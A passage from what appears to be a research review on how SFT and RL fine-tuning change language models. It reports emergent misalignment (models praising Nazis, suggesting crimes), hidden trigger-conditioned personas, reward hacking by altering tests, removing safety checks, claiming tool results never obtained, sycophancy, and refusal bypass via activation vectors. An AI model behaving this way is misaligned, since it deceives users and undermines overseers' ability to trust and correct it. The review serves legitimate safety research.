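| OpenAI moderation (training task) | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 |
| XSTest | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 |

SFT gave lower calibration error than RL on every test. However, the starting models appear to be Qwen's released assistants, not its base models, and they were already highly overconfident. RL barely changed their confidence, and Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the RL models' calibration error to better accuracy. On this measure, RL preserved the starting models' behaviour, including their overconfidence, while SFT improved it.

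The comparison also favours SFT because the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token, such as "B". The SFT models gave this token immediately, but the RL models reasoned first. Once a model has written reasoning that concludes the answer is B, the next token is almost certain to be "B", however uncertain the model was at the start. Yaldiz and colleagues acknowledge that the final token merely extracts a decision already made. Sampling many complete answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, would show whether the reasoning led to different answers.

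Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data for seven tasks. SFT reduced the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. For open-ended tasks, they measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The training data included this question, so SFT directly taught the model how often to say "Yes". The model had also already been trained with RL before the experiment. The result is therefore good evidence that SFT can repair calibration, but it doesn't show much about whether SFT preserves a base model's calibration.

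The confidence a model states in words follows a similar pattern when SFT targets it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), SFT designed to improve stated confidence cut the calibration error from 34.4% to 14.2% on familiar tasks and from 46.9% to 25.5% on unfamiliar ones. Ordinary RLVR left the models miscalibrated. Following this SFT with RL that rewarded accurate confidence improved calibration further.

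RL with such a reward can fail without that preparation. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an RL run of 437 steps in which the model's average stated confidence stayed at 91–93% while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. SFT from the same starting model reached an error of 0.031. The researchers had tuned the RL runs only lightly, so better tuning might have worked.

### Why good calibration does not mean unchanged answers

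Even if SFT kept a model perfectly calibrated, the strict reading of the claim could still be false. Suppose a base model and an SFT model each answer the same ten questions with 80% confidence and get eight right. If the base model misses the first two and the SFT model misses the last two, both are perfectly calibrated, yet their most common answers differ on four questions. Grouping answers by meaning also hides differences in wording, so a one-word reply and a friendly paragraph count as the same answer.

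A model can also stay calibrated after its answers become much less diverse. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answer to each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. If training teaches it to answer all 100 correctly every time, it is still perfectly calibrated, although its distribution has changed a great deal. But if its answers become less diverse and its accuracy stays the same, confidence measured by sampling must rise above accuracy, unless the model was underconfident to begin with.

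A base model's confidence also seems to be a poor guide to whether a tuned model's answers are correct. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) took answers from five tuned Qwen3 models and used the matching base models' probabilities to estimate which were correct. Agreement among the tuned model's own samples predicted correctness better for every model and dataset. The tuned models' training included more than SFT, so the result is not evidence against SFT in particular.

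## Whether training on one kind of prompt changes answers to others

Since 2025, researchers have found several cases in which SFT on a narrow dataset changed a model's answers to unrelated questions, sometimes drastically. Developers often fine-tune a model on one kind of task, such as writing code or answering medical questions, and expect its other answers to stay the same. But the SFT loss covers only the training prompts, so it doesn't directly penalize changes to other answers. RL can also change answers to unrelated questions, although the results vary more from study to study.

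### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned chat assistants on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. They then asked the tuned models eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would choose if granted one wish.

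Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the tuned models praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell to 47.4%. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, both of which were already assistants. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict the effect.

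Two control datasets helped explain the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this data also gave normal answers to the eight questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request made the difference because it gave the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code.

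This explanation fits the view that fine-tuning selects a character. Very weak evidence for a character in each example could add up to a large change. Suppose that, before training, a malicious character writes 0.1% of the assistant's answers, and that each insecure answer is 0.1% more probable from this character than from a helpful one. After 6,000 examples, the odds in favour of the malicious character have grown by a factor of $1.001^{6000} \approx 400$, and its share is about 29%. If the user had asked for the flaw in each example, both characters would be equally likely to supply it, and the share would stay at 0.1%.

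### How widely the effect occurs

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately and tested it on 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

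Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the correct ones did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ten ways to get money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. Training on a mixture of good and bad answers caused mild misalignment when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or when three quarters of the code was insecure.

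Other experiments show that narrow training doesn't always have this effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT, on three sets of harmful advice, with ordinary chat data mixed in. Only one of the six fine-tuned models became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that the misalignment appeared late in training, when the model had almost finished learning its task. Stopping earlier prevented it while keeping 93% of the task performance on average. As with forgetting, much of the damage may come from training harder than the task requires.

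In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. The overall rate therefore gives little idea of how a model's answers have changed.

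In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on harmful answers for each of 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising). Misalignment spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks. For example, a model trained to give harmful medical advice would be more likely to give harmful financial advice than to write a harmful medical summary. The models also gave more misaligned answers to open-ended questions than to prompts that allowed few coherent harmful replies.

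### Changes that standard tests miss

A tuned model can seem normal until a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same instruction, the rate was 22.3% even when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code.

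They found the same pattern with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The tuned GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The control with legitimate requests for insecure code was also less harmless than it had seemed. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions included a note about preparing class materials, while GPT-4o models barely changed.

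A small part of a dataset can teach a model a character that it shows only in response to certain prompts. In a study of what they called weird generalisation, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. The other examples, about 3,000 of them, were ordinary ones that the model had written itself. Dubiński and colleagues later tested models trained this way. When questions asked for the unusual format, the models gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned. Without the format, they behaved normally.

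Because of these hidden changes, a developer can't conclude from a low score on a standard test that a model's behaviour has stayed the same. The test covers only its own prompts, and the developer may not know which details of the training data will matter.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data seems to have nothing to do with the trait that the model acquires. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used a typical procedure:

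1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 examples.
3. They train a second copy of the same model, the student, on these examples with SFT. The student never receives the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal and count how often the answer mentions cats.

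The student often acquires the teacher's preference. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier traced the effect to a few numbers in the data where teachers with different traits would have made different choices. When they left these numbers out of the loss, the effect disappeared.

Nief and colleagues show that the transfer can be very strong but can depend heavily on the system prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The model was then trained, with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. After training, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers with the same system prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt.

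Nief and colleagues trained most of their student models with LoRA, which trains only added weights. The transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model, so they consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues had also found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so those results don't show whether LoRA is necessary.

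Subliminal learning fits the view that fine-tuning selects behaviours the starting model can already produce. The teacher is the starting model with a prompt about an animal, so the student's new answers are ones the starting model would also give under that prompt. But a human reader could not infer a love of wolves from the lists of numbers the student is trained on. Fine-tuning can therefore select a behaviour through accidental links inside the model, as well as through what the examples mean.

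### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Even harmless training data can make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five such datasets. In 84 of the versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. The table shows this share for three of the models.

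| Model and method | Before fine-tuning | Range after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 0.7% | 0.3–59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 3.1% | 1.4–33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3.1% | 40.6–70.8% |
| Ministral 8B, LoRA | 24.3% | 21.9–91.7% |

The LoRA runs used all five datasets, whereas the runs that trained all weights used only the three with general or coding instructions. These three caused most of the damage. After 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave a plan when asked about robbing a bank, but it still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics. Repeating a run with a different random seed could also change the rate by up to 26 points.

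Cao and colleagues then tested whether the models had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 models. But by the last token before the answer, the models' activity for harmful requests had become more like their activity for harmless ones, and this shift was largest in the models that complied most. Fine-tuning had thus left the distinction in place but weakened its connection to refusal. The probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe detects.

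### What this does to the strict reading

The strict reading already failed on bare questions, because SFT teaches a model to answer them differently. These experiments show that it can also fail on prompts far from the training data, even though the training examples don't call for different answers there.

However, the starting models were already assistants, as in most studies of forgetting, so models that lost refusals did not necessarily move away from the base model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the same concern about emergent misalignment, which may partly reflect forgotten safety training.

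The OpenAI experiments suggest that such forgetting is not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated them with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test prompts, mostly in a few narrow areas. After training on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version. But OpenAI had already trained the helpful-only model as an assistant, using a reward model, so this result cannot show how a base model would respond to the same fine-tuning.

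### Broad misalignment after reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with RL. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on questions about code, health, law and car maintenance, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became more misaligned on unrelated prompts as training went on, while RL that rewarded accurate answers did not have this effect. The model learned only from scores on its own answers, without harmful examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that general misalignment is easy to bring out, perhaps because the model already represents it.

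In its written reasoning, the tuned model sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". Its answers became less coherent later in training, so the researchers measured misalignment at the last point before incoherence passed a set limit.

Reward hacking is a more realistic danger than a developer rewarding bad advice on purpose. In reward hacking, a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by altering the tests its program has to pass. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in the company's own programming environments. Models that learned to cheat there also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

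Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used programming problems with three deliberate flaws in the scoring. In one version, they described the flaws in the prompt but told the model not to exploit them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents that described the flaws.

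Most of the models learned to cheat, but they did not consistently become misaligned. When the prompt described the flaws, the most misaligned models averaged 4–6% across six tests of misalignment. After training on the documents, the highest average was 12.8%. Most of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, on which the model misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with only 2.5% on the questions from the original insecure-code study. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a clearer effect in a simpler environment, where reward hacking raised misalignment both with and without prior training on documents.

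Golechha and colleagues began their document experiments on Olmo with true base models, which is rare in this research. But before RL, they trained the models on the documents and then on 100,000 instruction examples. The documents alone increased misalignment in the larger model, and misalignment in the smaller one rose slightly even after RL without any flaws to exploit. Reward hacking can therefore account for only part of the total change from the base model.

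### Whether the method matters

None of these studies trained the same model towards the same bad behaviour with both SFT and RL. Wang and colleagues came close when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programs that cheated on tests, and studied a version of o3-mini that had learned through RL to cheat about 80% of the time. Neither model gave misaligned answers to the 44 standard prompts. Both became more likely to report results from tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task. GPT-4o also became more likely to invent facts about events after its training, while o3-mini did not. The similar results suggest that what a model learns to do matters more than the training method, although the two models differ in many other ways.

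The starting model may still affect the results of SFT and RL differently. In the experiments with bad advice, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned models were after SFT. After RL, the safety-trained o3-mini was much less misaligned than the helpful-only version. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers, as in RL.

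One reason, according to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), is that RL can reinforce only what the model samples. The paper's experiments used GRPO with five answers to each of 600 prompts, so a harmful reply that the model gives once in a thousand attempts would turn up only about three times in the whole run. SFT on harmful examples doesn't depend on the model producing them itself.

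SFT can also change answers to unrelated questions less when the model wrote the training text itself. Dubiński and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4.1 to give confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt in every example telling it to do so. They trained one version on answers written by GPT-4.1 and another on answers written by Qwen3-32B. When asked unrelated questions with the same system prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen3-32B's. DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave fewer misaligned replies after training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

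On-policy training is less protective when a misaligned model provides the feedback. Askin and colleagues used a misaligned teacher to train a student on harmless prompts, either through SFT on the teacher's answers or through on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote its own answers and the teacher scored every token. On-policy distillation made the student more misaligned than SFT did, even though it involved no training on text the teacher wrote. A score for every token contains far more information than the single reward in ordinary RL, so RL with an automatic check would probably transfer much less. The researchers also used LoRA, which Nief and colleagues found was necessary for subliminal learning in the models they tested.

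### Whether the harmful character was already there

Supporters of the selection reading can answer that the misaligned character was already in the base model. Pretraining text contains many villains, and narrow training may only make the model more likely to write like one. On this view, emergent misalignment refutes the strict reading but supports the selection reading.

The best evidence for this comes from the models' internal activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, trained on the base version of GPT-4o, to compare GPT-4o before and after it learned to give bad advice. They looked for features that had become more active, then tested whether these features affected behaviour. The most influential was one they called the "toxic persona" feature, which is active on speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Artificially strengthening it made the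 original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The increase in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main experiments.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that training on bad advice also weakens features associated with the usual assistant. Strengthening one of them reduced misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web pages for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

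The change is also easy to reverse, as expected if training only made an existing character more likely. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well. However, Rao and colleagues report that in their own experiments, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

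Like the earlier autoencoder evidence, the findings about features may overstate how much carries over from pretraining, because an autoencoder built on a base model has no features for anything the model learns later. The causal tests show that the old features contribute to the change, but not that they account for all of it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the explanation in terms of characters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they could predict the effect from the base model's internal representations of the prompts. The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one tuned model to another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports instead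 that different training runs converge on the same direction. It also finds that the general solution is more stable and efficient than one confined to the training task.

Li and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that training selects a single evil character that appears whatever the prompt. So are the models that misbehave only when a prompt mentions fishing. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models may learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only in certain contexts. This version still holds that training selects characters, but it is harder to refute because a suitable set of characters and triggers could explain almost any pattern of answers.

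A better test would name the source of the character in advance and remove it from the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes something close to this, using four models whose pretraining treated text about AI differently. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no version of the pretraining was consistently better than the others. This is evidence against the idea that the harmful character comes mainly from stories about dangerous AI. The character could still come from text about human villains, as the web pages found by Vetter and colleagues suggest, and none of these studies pretrained a model without such text.

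A second test would compare a prompted base model with its SFT version, as the earlier comparisons did. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies misalignment caused by eight examples of bad advice in a prompt, without training, mainly in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effect depends partly on whether the prompt presents the examples as a text to continue. If a fixed prompt of this kind made a base model give the same harmful answers to unrelated questions as its SFT version, at similar rates, that would strongly support the selection reading. If no short prompt could do so, the claim that the character was already there would be much weaker.

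## Whether the base model's traits persist and can be recovered

If narrow training can bring out a villainous character that the base model could already write, other base-model traits may survive fine-tuning too. A trait is unchanged if the tuned model shows it as often as before on the same prompts. It is suppressed but recoverable if it disappears from ordinary answers but returns under an unusual prompt, or after less training than it would take to teach it from scratch. Otherwise it is lost, though researchers can show only that particular attempts to recover it have failed.

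### Early tests of flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, is the trait that has been studied the longest. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models prompts in which a user described their background and opinions, then asked which of two answers the assistant preferred. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that large pretrained models already sided with the user, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's largest base models, but instruction tuning made it stronger in those models.

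*OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (nostalgebraist, 2023) reports a different result. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Rewording the end of the prompt changed these figures to 56.7% and 52.6%. An earlier run by nostalgebraist, on questions about language research, also included tuned models. The base model code-davinci-002 scored 57%, while two models tuned from it, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 95% and 93%. OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, so a model could become strongly sycophantic without it.

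The two companies' base models may have differed because of their pretraining data, which neither company published. A base model might also agree because text that expresses an opinion is often followed by more text with the same opinion. In that case, agreement would be an accurate prediction and little evidence of how the model treats users.

### Flattery after each stage of training

Open models now allow a more direct comparison. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three model families after each stage of training. The table covers the two families that went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR. The opinion test reuses questions from Perez and colleagues. The advice test measures how often a model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The rebuttal test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical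 or medical question when the user objects.

| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Rebuttals, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
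| Rebuttals, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

SFT caused the largest change in five of the six rows. The exception is OLMo 3 on opinions, where RLVR added 11.7 points and SFT added 8.0. On rebuttals, DPO and RLVR moved OLMo 3 partway back towards the base model.

These figures do not show that SFT is inherently the stronger influence, because it came first, when the model had most to learn about being an assistant, and used 17 times as many examples as DPO for OLMo 3 and 7 times as many for Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues also note that much of the SFT data was written by other companies' models that had already been through preference training. Some of the flattery that appears at the SFT stage could therefore come from those models' RLHF, as could some of the loss of diversity.

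Yao and colleagues argue that a count of changed answers mixes how strongly the user's claim influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer. They measured the model's probability for each option in multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". The model's lead is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push is how much the claim reduces this lead. The suggested answer can become the model's top choice only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a claim pushes it by 2, while its tuned version has a lead of 5 and the same claim pushes it by 3. Only the base model changes its answer, although the claim had more influence on the tuned one.

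In 13 checkpoints from five lineages, post-training multiplied the lead by 2 to 20 but hardly changed the relative influence of different sources. For example, base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a record of mistakes. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the base and released models gave more weight to the same source in 196 of 200 cases.

When the user objected "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence. The change began at the SFT stage. Tülu 3 abandoned answers most often after SFT and less often after DPO, whereas in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage.

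The high base-model figures in the rebuttal test seem to conflict with this result, possibly because those rebuttals escalated from a simple objection to arguments and citations. Base models may resist a bare objection and still follow a detailed argument. The result also depends on the base model. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 lineages through 741 checkpoints and found that most models already gave way to users before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, a user's contrary opinion raised the model's chance of changing its answer by 0.24 at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The figure reached 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the developers adding data that included instructions. A trait in a recent base model may therefore come from examples of assistants rather than from ordinary web text.

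### Which questions a model gives way on

Two models can change their answers equally often when a user disagrees, but on different questions. Huang and Cai tested this with 240 short moral accounts. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, added either a contrary opinion or a neutral remark from the user, and measured how much more often the verdict changed after the opinion than after the remark.

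Hermes 3 and Meta's own instruction-tuned model both came from the same Llama 3.1 8B base. Both were asked to judge the narrator's behaviour in written accounts, including one where the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user's opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

Huang and Cai then asked how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the questions on which a released model gives way:

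1. They predicted the released model's pattern from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure.
2. They repeated the prediction with one more piece of information, how much the earlier checkpoint gave way on each question.
3. They calculated how much of the remaining error this removed, using questions they had left out when fitting the prediction.

The score is

$$I = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{with}}}{E_{\text{without}}}$$

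where $E_{\text{with}}$ and $E_{\text{without}}$ are the squared errors with and without the extra information. A score of 1 means that the checkpoint's behaviour under pressure predicts the released model's perfectly, and 0 means that it adds nothing. The table gives the base model's score for seven models trained from OLMo 3 7B. Huang and Cai presented the conversations either with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels or in the models' chat template.

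| Released model | Training from the base | Score, plain labels | Score, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Think | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | RL only | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| RL-Zero, code | RL only | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| RL-Zero, general | RL only | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| RL-Zero, mixture | RL only | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | RL only | 0.33 | 0.05 |

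This is the closest to a direct test of whether SFT or RL better preserves a trait that nobody was training for, and the result favours RL. With plain labels, the base model predicts every RL-only model far better than it predicts either model that went through SFT. Most of the change in the Think line also happened during SFT. With plain labels, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.89 as a predictor of the final model, while the base model scored 0.04.

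The comparison has the same weakness as the diversity results, because most of the RL-Zero models had improved little. The scores also fall as the rewarded task gets closer to what an assistant does. The model rewarded for following instructions has a chat-template score of only 0.05, about as low as the SFT lines. RL that turned a base model into a capable assistant might change the pattern as much as SFT does.

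The Instruct and Think models can still have inherited traits from the base model despite their low scores, because the score leaves out whatever the base model's answers without pressure already predict. On the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 routes, those answers alone explained 30–45% of the final pattern at some pretraining checkpoints. For models that went through SFT, adding the base model's internal activity improved the prediction by a further 0.07 to 0.18. Some of this gain was not specific to the lineage, since the internal activity of unrelated models also helped slightly.

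These tests measure whether a model echoes or gives in to an opinion, but not which opinion it would express unprompted. The best evidence on that is still the Olmo study of diversity, in which answers to questions about contested values became much more alike after SFT.

### Refusals in base models

Base models refuse some harmful requests even before fine-tuning. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that several base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless ones.

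In two of the model families, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the same direction in the model's internal activity controlled refusals before and after fine-tuning. Adding a vector taken from the chat model made the base model refuse, and the researchers could also use the vector to bypass refusals. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

Both families are recent enough for their pretraining data to include chatbot conversations, and Qwen's developers have said they add instruction data during pretraining. The same experiments on LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, did not support the idea that fine-tuning reinforced an existing mechanism. But refusals can also come from other text. In a follow-up check, *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that Pythia 12B, trained on an older public collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests. When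 the prompt began with a short description of a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, although many refusals were clumsy.

The Pythia result fits the selection interpretation well, since one fixed prompt brought out a behaviour that developers usually get by fine-tuning. It does not show that the prompted model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as a chat model does, because a model that refused everything after that prompt would get the same score on harmful requests.

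### Moving the effect of fine-tuning to another model

Another way to look for the base model inside a tuned one is to separate what each stage of training contributed. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, start from an identity:

$$\log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \Delta(x, y), \qquad \Delta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

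This holds for any two models that give every answer some probability, so by itself it reveals nothing about fine-tuning. The useful step is to calculate the difference $\Delta$ from a small pair of models and add it to a large base model. Mitchell and colleagues call this emulated fine-tuning. They apply it to each candidate next token $w$:

$$q(w) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{large}}(w)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{small}}(w)}$$

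One of their illustrations is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model understands that the answer should be a place but doesn't know which one. The large base model knows the place but may give the year instead. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
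| Another city | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Combining the small models' preference for a place over a year with the large model's knowledge of which place is correct puts Paris first. Neither the large base model nor the small tuned model would have ranked it first alone.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with GPT-4 as the judge. Adding the small models' difference to a large base model produced about 70% of the large tuned model's gain in factual accuracy over the small tuned model, but only about 30% of its gain in helpfulness. Adding the large models' difference to a small base model had roughly the opposite result. Knowledge therefore seems to depend mostly on the size of the pretrained model, and helpfulness on the size of the model that was fine-tuned.

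Adding the small chat model's difference from its own base model to Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter base model improved programming performance very little. The combination solved 22.0% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 20.7% for the large base model alone. The small chat model solved 12.8%, so most of the combination's lead over it came from the large base model.

Researchers can also scale the difference. Multiplying $\Delta$ by 0 gives the base model, by 1 gives the tuned model, and by a value in between gives a blend. Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to train one small model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then combined their differences with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ smoothly traded helpfulness against harmlessness without retraining.

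This supports the view that much of what fine-tuning adds is a separable preference among answers. But the calculation requires the original base model, so it does not show that the base model's behaviour survives in the tuned model's weights. The method also worked on SFT models and on the RLHF-trained Llama-2-chat, so its success does not distinguish SFT from RLHF.

### Whether further training brings the old behaviour back

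Training the tuned model again gives more direct evidence that the base model's traits persist. In 2025, Ji and colleagues reported that further training moves an aligned model back towards its pretrained behaviour more readily than further away from it. They called this elasticity and explained it through data compression, arguing that a model's fit to a small alignment dataset is much easier to disturb than its fit to its vast pretraining data, so the model loses its alignment first.

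Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a different account of this rebound. They briefly trained base models to follow instructions, then used SFT on safe answers to harmful requests, followed by SFT on unsafe answers. Safety fell rapidly to its original level, however long the training on safe answers had lasted. Similarly, models that had learned broadly misaligned behaviour lost it after a few steps of training on harmless data. The effect therefore doesn't specifically favour unsafe behaviour.

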